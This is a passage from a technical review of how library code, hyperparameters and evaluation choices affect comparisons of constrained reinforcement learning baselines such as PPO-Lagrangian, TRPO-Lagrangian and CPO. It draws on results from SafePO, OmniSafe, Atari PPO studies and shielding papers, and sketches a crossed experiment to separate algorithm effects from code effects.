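| Learning-rate annealing | Not listed | Not listed | Configurable, policy only | Off |
| Early stopping | On estimated KL divergence | Target of 0.02 | Configurable, checked after each pass | Above 0.03, checked after each pass |
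| Units per hidden layer | 256 | 64, or 256 for Ant and Doggo | 64 | 128 |
| Rule for λ | Plain | Plain, with Adam | Plain | PID |
| Starting value of λ | Not listed | 0.001 | Configurable | Set by the first measured cost |
| Step size of λ | Not listed | 0.035 | Configurable | Constants of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 |

The libraries differ most on observation scaling, network width and the multiplier, and least on value clipping, which is off by default in every library that mentions it. Reducing each hidden layer from 256 to 64 units cuts the weights between the two layers from 65,536 to 4,096. SafePO's smaller batches allow 500 updates in a run of 10 million steps, compared with about 333 in Ray and colleagues' runs.

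Some of these choices reflect what the code was written for. SourcePulse describes safety-starter-agents as code for comparing algorithms on equal terms, with some loss of sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience). If a later paper takes PPO-Lagrangian from this code and compares it with a new method that scales its observations, the comparison is unfair. Comparisons among the library's own algorithms don't have this problem, because none of them scale observations.

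Defaults can also differ between algorithms in the same library. SafePO trains PPO-Lagrangian's critics with a learning rate of 0.0003, 40 iterations per batch and minibatches of 64. For TRPO-Lagrangian, it uses a learning rate of 0.001, 10 iterations and minibatches of 128. If an iteration is one pass over the batch, PPO-Lagrangian's critics take up to 12,500 gradient steps per batch and TRPO-Lagrangian's about 1,560. A difference between the two algorithms' results in SafePO could therefore come from how their critics are trained as well as from how they update the policy.

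### Three programs on the same ten tasks

The most direct evidence on how much the library matters for constrained baselines comes from Ji and colleagues, who compared SafePO's implementations with those of the same algorithms in safety-starter-agents and Sven Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms. In four of the ten tasks, the point or car robot reaches goals or presses buttons, and in the other six a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. Each algorithm ran with at least three seeds and a cost limit of 25.

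They divided each return by PPO's return and each cost by the cost limit, so a result above 1 for cost means the limit was exceeded. Their summary score is the average return over the ten tasks divided by the average cost. The averages and the counts in the last column below are calculated from their results for each task.

| Algorithm | Program | Average return | Average cost | Return ÷ cost | Tasks within the limit |
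|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 6 of 10 |
| CPO | safety-starter-agents | 0.46 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 3 of 10 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.25 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 5 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 5 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | safety-starter-agents | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 8 of 10 |
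| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 7 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | safety-starter-agents | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8 of 10 |

Whether CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian does better by the ratio depends on the library. CPO does better in SafePO (0.56 to 0.51) but worse in safety-starter-agents (0.27 to 0.40) and RL-Safety-Algorithms (0.17 to 0.46).

#### Problems with the ratio

The ratio of return to cost doesn't show whether an agent stays within the cost limit, which defines the problem. An agent that earns 0.6 of PPO's return exactly at the limit scores 0.60. One that matches PPO's return but exceeds the limit by 50% scores 0.67, and an overcautious one with 0.3 of PPO's return at 0.4 of the limit scores 0.75. The first agent has the higher return of the two that meet the limit, but the lowest score of the three. On PointGoal1, unconstrained PPO scores 0.52 at almost twice the limit, while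 SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.31.

Counting tasks within the limit respects the constraint, but an agent that does almost nothing can pass. In safety-starter-agents, TRPO-Lagrangian kept the humanoid at 0.01 times the limit but achieved only 5% of PPO's return.

#### How solid is the reversal?

CPO ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO only because of the humanoid velocity task, where TRPO-Lagrangian's cost reached 2.38 times the limit, far more than on any other task. Without that task, TRPO-Lagrangian's ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.57 and CPO's falls from 0.56 to 0.48, so TRPO-Lagrangian ranks higher in all three programs. The counts of tasks within the limit are no more reliable, since one of TRPO-Lagrangian's five failures in SafePO had a cost of 25.23 against a limit of 25. With so few seeds and no error bars, the two algorithms are best treated as tied in SafePO.

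On these ten tasks, switching libraries changed CPO's results more than replacing CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian inside SafePO did. CPO's average cost ranges from 0.90 times the limit in SafePO to 1.73 times in safety-starter-agents, a gap of 0.83, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian differ by 0.12 within SafePO. CPO's average return also halves from SafePO to RL-Safety-Algorithms.

These results also suggest that the implementation contributed to CPO's poor performance in Safety Gym. On the four tasks with the point and car robots, CPO's average cost was 2.79 times the limit in safety-starter-agents, 2.46 in RL-Safety-Algorithms and 1.52 in SafePO. Because the tasks were the same, code and settings must account for a large part of the excess, though some of it may be due to chance. But CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks in all three libraries, which supports Ray and colleagues' view that such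 tasks are hard for it.

#### Where the programs differ

The humanoid results suggest that some causes lie in code the algorithms share, because three different update rules are unlikely to fail on the same robot for separate reasons. In safety-starter-agents, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian reached 5%, 5% and 7% of PPO's return on this task. In SafePO, they reached 71%, 72% and 72%.

Missing observation scaling is a likely cause of safety-starter-agents' lower returns, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found scaling crucial on every task except Hopper. Something else must also contribute, because safety-starter-agents fell behind on Hopper too, with returns 29% to 41% of PPO's, compared with 58% to 73% for SafePO. The two programs differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the other cause.

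The tasks a program was written for also matter. Ji and colleagues included FOCOPS, the simpler successor to CPO, and compared their SafePO version with the original code. On the six velocity tasks, the original was better on both measures, with an average return of 0.60 against 0.55 and a cost of 0.47 against 0.66. On the other four tasks, the original's cost averaged 3.44 times the limit, compared with 1.25 times for SafePO. FOCOPS was developed on velocity tasks, so its original settings may not have suited robots that navigate around hazards. RL-Safety-Algorithms may have had the same problem, because Gronauer's own benchmark uses different tasks.

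#### Who ran the comparison

Ji and colleagues wrote SafePO, chose the measure and ran the tests. They conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the other implementations. This is true for the ratio, but SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on five tasks, while the other two versions did so on seven and eight. Ray and colleagues' ranking puts the limit first, so SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian is the weakest of the three when ranked by the number of tasks within the limit.

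A library's developers also know which settings suit it. Ji and colleagues publish hyperparameters for SafePO but not for the other libraries, so a user can't tell how much of SafePO's lead would remain if someone had tuned the others to these tasks with equal care. This doesn't make the results wrong, but they are better evidence of large gaps between libraries than of which library is best. The checks above are possible because Ji and colleagues published the results task by task.

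### Five PPO programs on 56 games

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in ordinary reinforcement learning, run by researchers who had no library to promote. They trained PPO agents on 56 Atari games with five implementations: OpenAI's Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They used the same hyperparameter values in all five and trained five agents per game with each.

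An agent scored 0 if it played as well as random actions and 1 if it matched a professional human tester. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above 1, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Almost any new method would have looked good against a PPO baseline from RLlib or Tianshou.

FSRL runs on the Tianshou framework and imports its data structures, but defines its own policy loss and training loop. Hundal and colleagues suspected serious bugs in the two weaker implementations but did not look for them, so their results don't show whether FSRL's PPO inherits the problem.

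The three stronger programs performed about equally well when averaged over all games, but their scores differed significantly on nine games. Testing 56 games at the 5% level should produce about three significant differences by chance, so a few of the nine may not be real, but the largest clearly are. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points, while Stable Baselines3 averaged 881,192 and CleanRL 946,388.

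The gap on Atlantis came from the environment library rather than PPO. Baselines used Gym, an older library that allowed longer episodes than its replacement, Gymnasium. Gymnasium ended each episode after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in Baselines, its average on Atlantis fell to 848,218, and the three programs no longer differed significantly on that game or on two others. Differences in gradient clipping, and in whether the programs averaged gradients across processes, did not explain the gaps. The programs still differed on six games, for reasons the researchers could not find after reading the source code.

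Differences in episode length between libraries should concern users of constrained baselines, because an agent can accumulate more cost in a longer episode. If one library ended episodes after 500 steps and another after 1,000, an agent that was unsafe in 4% of steps, at a cost of 1 each, would have a total cost of 20 in the first and 40 in the second. With a cost limit of 25, only the second library would penalize the agent.

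#### Changing a study's conclusions

Hundal and colleagues then tested whether changing the implementation could alter a published finding. They chose the 2017 reproducibility study that had attributed conflicting TRPO baselines to unreported hyperparameters. That study also recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, after tests on HalfCheetah with code other than the original. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of those experiments with Stable Baselines3's DDPG, training five agents per setting.

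| Setting | Finding in 2017 | Finding with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 400 and 300 units best | Tied with 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No scaling best | All three options tied |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but in both cases a winner became a tie, which is a weaker change than a loser becoming the winner. A tie can also mean that five runs were too few to detect a difference. The experiment covers only one task, so it shows that changing the program can undo a conclusion, but not how often this happens.

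A search of papers accepted at two large machine learning conferences in 2023 found 16 that ran this risk by using a substitute implementation or switching between implementations of one algorithm. Seven more were found elsewhere. Some of these papers used one implementation for some experiments and another for the rest. If the results differ only slightly between settings, the change of implementation could account for the whole difference.

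### Rankings under shared and default settings

For many comparisons, it is enough that the ranking of algorithms stays the same across libraries, even if absolute scores differ. *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether the ranking stays the same for PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. The experiments covered eight MuJoCo tasks and four sets of hyperparameters with five seeds each, or 1,440 runs in total.

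The three PPO programs differed in many of the details covered in earlier sections:

| Detail | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate annealing by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value clipping by default | No | Yes | No |
| Actions outside the allowed range | Clipped | Clipped | Avoided with tanh |
| Reward after a time limit | Estimated by the critic | Treated as zero | Estimated by the critic |
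| Gradient clipping | Yes | Yes | Apparently none |

Even settings with the same name can work differently. With value clipping on, CleanRL and TorchRL use the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors, as Baselines does, while Stable Baselines3 uses only the clipped error. Settings with the same purpose can also be defined differently. Stable Baselines3 and TorchRL users set the size of each minibatch, while CleanRL users set the number of minibatches. With a batch of 2,048 steps, entering 64 therefore gives minibatches of 64 steps in Stable Baselines3 and TorchRL but 32 steps in CleanRL. Janssens found that matching hyperparameters by hand was error-prone for this reason.

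When all three libraries used the same hyperparameters, the ranking of PPO, TD3 and SAC stayed mostly the same, with exceptions mainly on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the experiments. PPO's results varied most between libraries. "Half" is a rough figure because judging whether a ranking has changed is partly subjective when the intervals are wide, as they often are with five seeds.

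The finding about shared settings is only partly reassuring. TD3 and SAC reuse old experience and work quite differently from PPO, so the performance gaps between the three can be large. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are much more alike, and a small code change is more likely to reorder algorithms that perform almost equally. Constrained comparisons also rank agents on both reward and cost, and a slight change in cost can move an agent across the limit.

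The thesis also compared the libraries' results with those in the original papers. With the original hyperparameters, as far as each library allowed them, 38.9% of the results matched the published ones, 31.5% were worse and 29.6% were better. Newer versions of the tasks may explain some of these differences. Better baseline results can cause as much confusion as worse ones, because a new method compared with the lower published score will look better than it is.

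### Shared code bases

One response is to put every algorithm into a single code base. *GUARD (2023)* does this with a benchmark built on Safety Gym, Spinning Up and another safe reinforcement learning toolkit, SafeRL-Kit. It argues that a unified platform makes evaluation consistent and performance comparisons reliable. If two methods collect data and train their critics with the same code, a difference in their results is more likely to come from how they handle cost.

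However, a shared code base doesn't make the same settings work equally well for every method. A learning rate for λ that suits PPO-Lagrangian may not suit TRPO-Lagrangian, and CPO doesn't use one. Results from different code bases also remain hard to compare, and each new platform adds another implementation of PPO-Lagrangian.

*OmniSafe (2023)*, which introduced the library, addresses the second problem. It describes rigorous tests on Safety Gym and velocity tasks to confirm that the library's algorithms agree with the original papers, and the library includes example code for reproducing the results. But CPO has no single original result to match, because Achiam and colleagues' findings contradict those of Ray and colleagues. Ji is also the first author of both the OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium papers, so agreement between OmniSafe and SafePO would not be independent confirmation.

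Comparing final scores can also miss errors. The apparent sign error in OmniSafe's CPO rarely affects training, so it could go unnoticed in the learning curves for years.

Comparing single updates would be a more precise test. Two correct CPO programs with the same settings, network weights and batch should compute nearly the same step, so there would be no need to average out chance over dozens of training runs. The two-parameter example in the previous section would be enough to reveal the sign error.

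## What a comparison between constrained RL papers can show

Comparing single updates can show whether two programs implement the same algorithm. A paper that introduces a new method usually wants to show something else, that one algorithm is better than another, and it does so by training both and comparing their final return and cost. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The new method earned more return than the baseline, or kept to the cost limit when the baseline did not.
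2. The baseline ran under conditions as favorable as the new method's.
3. The two programs differed only in their algorithms.
4. Therefore the new algorithm is better.

A results table is evidence only for the claim about scores. Readers depend on the description of the experiment for the other two premises. That description often leaves out how the program normalizes advantages or initializes its networks. If either premise is false, the new program may still be better, but the new algorithm may not be the reason.

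### Few seeds and a sharp limit

Even the scores can be uncertain. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs of Lagrangian PPO in OmniSafe, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with ten seeds per setting. On the Hopper velocity task with a cost limit of 25, the PID rule ended with an average cost of 26.6 and a standard deviation of 15.7. If that is the spread between seeds, a 95% interval for the average runs from about 15 to 38, so ten seeds are too few to tell whether the method meets the limit. With five seeds and the same spread, the interval would run from about 7 to 46. Narrowing it to 2 on either side of the average would take about 240 seeds.

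Noise distorts comparisons more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning because Ray and colleagues' ranking considers the cost limit first. Suppose two identical agents have a true average cost of exactly 25, the limit toward which a Lagrangian method pushes the cost. Each agent's measured cost has an even chance of exceeding the limit, so in half of all comparisons one agent will pass and the other will fail.

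The choice of limit can also decide the winner. Spoor and colleagues tested each task at two limits. These are their results for two of the velocity tasks:

| Task | Cost limit | Plain rule for λ | PID rule for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | Return 1,683, cost 24.5 | Return 1,444, cost 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | Return 1,683, cost 358 | Return 1,713, cost 347 |
| Ant | 25 | Return 3,387, cost 27.8 | Return 3,332, cost 18.6 |
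| Ant | 400 | Return 2,727, cost 323 | Return 2,204, cost 377 |

By Ray and colleagues' ranking, the plain rule ranks higher on Hopper at the lower limit and on Ant at the higher one, while the PID rule ranks higher in the other two comparisons. Some of these differences are probably noise. On Ant at a limit of 400, the PID rule's return had a standard deviation of 4,392, about twice its average. Neither rule met the usual limit of 25 on PointGoal1, and neither did a fixed λ chosen for that limit.

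### Comparing frontiers instead of points

A single run of each method often can't show which is better, because one may earn more return while the other incurs less cost. Spoor and colleagues therefore draw a return-cost frontier, a curve of the return a method achieves at each level of cost. They trained PPO with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and plotted final return against final cost. They also used the balancing factor of Stooke and colleagues, so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal weight in every task.

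The curves of return against cost differ in shape between tasks. On PointCircle1, return drops steeply once the cost falls below about 20 but changes little above that. On the Hopper velocity task, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. A small difference in cost can therefore correspond to a large difference in return at one limit and almost none at another.

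Suppose a new method has a return of 12 at a cost of 20, and the baseline's only reported result is a return of 14 at a cost of 26. With a cost limit of 25, the new method ranks higher because the baseline exceeds the limit. If the baseline's frontier passes through a return of 10 at a cost of 20, the new method is better by 2 at that cost. But if the frontier passes through a return of 13 at that cost, the baseline is the better method and ranked lower only because its λ settled slightly too low.

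Drawing a frontier takes many more runs than making a single comparison. Spoor and colleagues drew theirs for one PPO implementation, varying λ, the update rule and the cost limit but not the code-level details. Their results therefore do not show how much the curves would shift with a different normalization or initialization.

### Copied scores and unequal tuning

When a paper copies a baseline's scores from an earlier publication, those scores reflect that publication's library, task versions, training length and seeds. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, CPO's average cost ranged from 0.90 to 1.73 times the limit across three libraries. A new method with an average cost of 1.2 times the limit could look safer or more dangerous than CPO, depending on which library's figure was used.

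Running the baseline again avoids this problem, but then the result depends on how well the researchers tune it. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm gains from separate tuning on each task. Let Γ(e,h) be its normalized score on task e with settings h, and let |E| be the number of tasks. The sensitivity is

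$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term uses the best settings for each task, and the second uses the best single group of settings for all tasks. Suppose one group scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while a second group scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning each task separately gives an average of 0.85, the best single group gives 0.65, and the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20. If a paper tunes its new method on each task but runs the baseline with a single group throughout, the new method leads by 0.20 even if the two algorithms are identical.

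Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalize advantages, observations or the critic's targets. They tested each algorithm with 625 combinations of four hyperparameters on five simulated robot tasks, running each combination 200 times per task, for more than 4.3 million runs in total. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch raised the tuned score by more than it raised the sensitivity. Two other variants, which divide advantages by the range of recent return estimates, raised the sensitivity more than the score. None of the six variants clearly improved both. The ranking of plain PPO and one of these variants also changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned for each task.

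Andrychowicz and colleagues found that advantage normalization hardly mattered. The entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards random behavior, may explain why their result differs from that of Adkins and colleagues. Normalization changes the size of the advantages relative to this bonus, whose weight Adkins and colleagues varied from 0.001 to 10.

Those tasks had no cost signal. A Lagrangian baseline has more settings, including λ's starting value and learning rate, so it may lose even more when researchers leave it at its defaults. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to λ's learning rate, whereas its own method, USL, produced almost identical learning curves once its penalty was large enough. One poorly chosen value would therefore hurt the Lagrangian baselines but not USL.

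A comparison that uses the same hyperparameter values for every method can still be unfair, because values that suit one method can handicap another. *EigenSafe* (2025), which proposes a new way to assess safety, lists identical values across all baselines among its efforts to ensure fairness. This prevents researchers from deliberately favoring one baseline, but equal tuning means putting the same effort into finding suitable values for each method.

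### When the base algorithm does most of the work

The shielding paper *RECREG* shows how much the underlying algorithm can contribute. One of its tests uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. Under the first of two safety rules, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must avoid being hit. The deep learning version of RECREG builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model, whereas the PPO-Lagrangian and CPO implementations came from OmniSafe.

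| Method | Return | Violations per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506 | 25.6 |
| CPO | 543 | 23.9 |
| DreamerV3 without a safety mechanism | 2,440 | 5.3 |
| RECREG on DreamerV3 | 3,140 | 4.4 |

RECREG beats PPO-Lagrangian by a wide margin on both return and violations, but so does DreamerV3 on its own. Plain DreamerV3 closes 73% of the gap between PPO-Lagrangian and RECREG in return and 96% of the gap in violations. The paper notes that following this safety rule largely coincides with playing well.

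The safety mechanism clearly matters for the second rule, which requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Plain DreamerV3 had 17.9 violations per 10,000 steps, about as many as PPO-Lagrangian's 16.8, while RECREG had 2.5. An older shielding method that also uses DreamerV3 had 2.0. Comparing RECREG only with PPO-Lagrangian would not have shown that the two shielding methods are about equally safe. The paper's main text compares RECREG with other methods built on DreamerV3, which is a fairer test.

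### Two cases in which PPO-Lagrangian earned little

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a shielded PPO with OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on small tasks such as crossing a bridge over lava. Both baselines seemed to learn the constraint but did not maximize reward across the tasks. The paper suggests they may converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict.

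A λ that starts too high and falls too slowly would fit the results, since it produces safe agents that earn little. A λ that starts low and rises too slowly is an unlikely explanation, because it would leave cost almost unpenalized early on, and the agent would be unsafe while it pursued reward. Short training is another possible explanation, since the runs lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps. The shield also had information that the baselines lacked, because it used the known probabilities of reaching unsafe states, whereas PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn about danger from experience.

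*RECREG* reports a similar failure and lists its multiplier settings. They differ greatly from SafePO's and from those of Spoor and colleagues:

| Source of settings | Starting λ | Learning rate of λ | Initial weight on reward after dividing by 1 + λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.001 | 0.035 | 99.9% |
| Spoor and colleagues | 1 | 0.035 | 50% |
| *RECREG* | 10 or 100 | 0.01 | 9% or 1% |

RECREG's starting values are 10,000 and 100,000 times SafePO's. They may suit RECREG's limits, such as a 5% chance of entering the lava, because those limits are much stricter than Safety Gym's.

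However, a high λ takes a long time to come down. With RECREG's batches of 2,048 steps, a run of 500,000 steps has about 244 updates. If λ falls by 0.01 per update, as it roughly would under Adam, it drops from 10 to 7.6 or from 100 to 97.6. Without Adam, each update would lower λ by only 0.0005 when the limit is 0.05 and the agent has no violations, because the agent is then 0.05 below the limit.

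On RECREG's bridge task, PPO-Lagrangian stayed out of the lava in 95.9% of episodes but earned a return of 0. The starting λ may have contributed, but two results in the same table suggest it was not the only cause. CPO, which has no starting λ, also earned 0. Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, earned 0.998 with a fixed penalty weight of 10, although that weight may not have the same effect in PPO-Lagrangian after normalization.

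Another possible cause is that the agents never found the reward. The task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, and the baselines had no entropy bonus to encourage exploration. On a different grid task, PPO-Lagrangian reached the full return of 1 with settings from the same list.

Running the bridge task with starting values of 0.001, 1, 10 and 100, each with and without an entropy bonus, would help separate these explanations. The published results do not show that the code or the settings caused the failure. The two papers share two authors and both take the PPO-Lagrangian baseline from OmniSafe, so they are not independent evidence about it.

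The right scale for λ is hard to guess. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) swept eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept at least 75% of the return earned without a penalty. In its CarGoal task, even 0.3 pushed the return below that threshold. The paper's agents work differently from PPO-Lagrangian, so the number does not transfer, but a similar sweep would show whether a starting value of 10 is reasonable for a given baseline.

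### An experiment that could separate algorithm from code

Engstrom and colleagues separated the two influences in ordinary reinforcement learning by running PPO and TRPO both with and without the code-level details. A constrained version would cross each algorithm with the same details in one program and measure both return and cost. Suppose it produced these results, which are invented for illustration, at a limit of 25:

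| | Without the details | With the details |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Return 10, cost 31 | Return 15, cost 25 |
| New method | Return 13, cost 24 | Return 16, cost 24 |

A paper that included the code-level details in the new method but not in PPO-Lagrangian would report that the new method's return was 6 higher and its cost 7 lower. When both implementations include the details, the new method's return is only 1 higher and its cost 1 lower. When neither includes them, its return is 3 higher and its cost 7 lower. The new method therefore depends less on the details, which is useful, but it is hardly better than a well-implemented baseline.

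Researchers would have to adapt some details to each algorithm, for example by keeping CPO's units matched and annealing the KL limit where PPO anneals its learning rate.

They would also have to tune each cell of the table separately. Changing how a program normalizes advantages also changes the effective multiplier, so if the learning rate for λ stayed fixed, the experiment would mostly test a faster or slower multiplier. A fair procedure would try the same number of randomly chosen settings in each cell, pick the setting with the highest return among those within the limit, and rerun it with new seeds, because the best of 20 noisy results is partly due to luck.

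Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials still favors those with fewer settings. CPO has no learning rate for λ, so 20 trials cover its settings more thoroughly than PPO-Lagrangian's. Researchers could report results after 5, 10 and 20 trials to show whether the ranking depends on the amount of tuning, as it did for Adkins and colleagues.

The final report would give intervals for the differences in return and cost at two or more cost limits. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits for each of their tasks, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, so that one falls on a steep part of the frontier and the other on a flatter part.

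Such an experiment is feasible if it treats the details as a single bundle. Testing PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, each with and without the bundle, gives six cells. Twenty settings with three seeds each, plus ten final runs, make 70 runs per cell and task, or 1,680 runs on four tasks. At the computing speed Spoor and colleagues report, runs of 10 million steps would take about 11,000 processor core-hours, a fifth of what their study used. Testing every combination of five separate details would require 26,880 runs and about 177,000 core-hours. It would make sense to test the bundle first and split it up only if it had a large effect.

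I found no crossed experiment of this kind on PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO, though one could exist in an appendix or a thesis. Among the closest studies, Ji and colleagues compared whole libraries, and Adkins and colleagues tuned individual normalization variants only for reward.

### Is a shared library enough?

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running every method in one library, and for closely related methods this may be almost enough. *GUARD* compares TRPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-FAC, which sets the multiplier with a network instead of using a single λ. TRPO-FAC had higher reward but also higher cost, most clearly on the Swimmer and Ant robots. The network is the likely cause because the two methods are otherwise so similar, though it also has its own settings to tune.

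*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) similarly compares three rules for updating λ, all with PPO and five seeds. Its own method also includes an adjustment to prevent the large policy updates that a high λ can cause. The comparison isolates the effect of the update rule only if the two baselines have an equivalent adjustment.

A shared library is less helpful for comparing algorithms when one of its choices suits some of them better than others. The mismatched units in OmniSafe's CPO code affect only CPO, so running all three baselines in OmniSafe doesn't show how they would compare if the units were correct.

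Shared choices can also hold back every method at once. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) ran several of OmniSafe's algorithms on nine planning and control problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing inventories, and concluded that some of the problems expose fundamental limitations in current approaches. The results show that these implementations struggled. But the costs in these problems include penalties for many kinds of violation, so they can have very different scales from Safety Gym's count of unsafe steps, and settings for λ that work in Safety Gym may not work there. A second implementation or a sweep of those settings would show whether the limitation lies in the algorithms.

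### Are the details part of the algorithm?

Someone choosing between two programs to download doesn't need to separate the effect of the method from that of its code-level details. A robot runs the complete program, so if a new method comes with better normalization, its users benefit from that too. A comparison of complete programs is enough for this choice, provided that the tasks and tuning resemble the intended use.

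Papers usually claim more than this. They attribute the improvement to a new way of handling cost, which other researchers then build on. If the improvement came from observation scaling instead, adding that to PPO-Lagrangian might achieve the same result with less effort.

Researchers can test whether a detail belongs to an algorithm by adding it to the baseline. If it helps both methods equally, there is no reason to credit the new method for it. If it helps only the new method, treating the detail and the method as a unit is reasonable. Stooke and colleagues followed this principle when they gave their Lagrangian baseline the same division by 1 + λ that their own method used.
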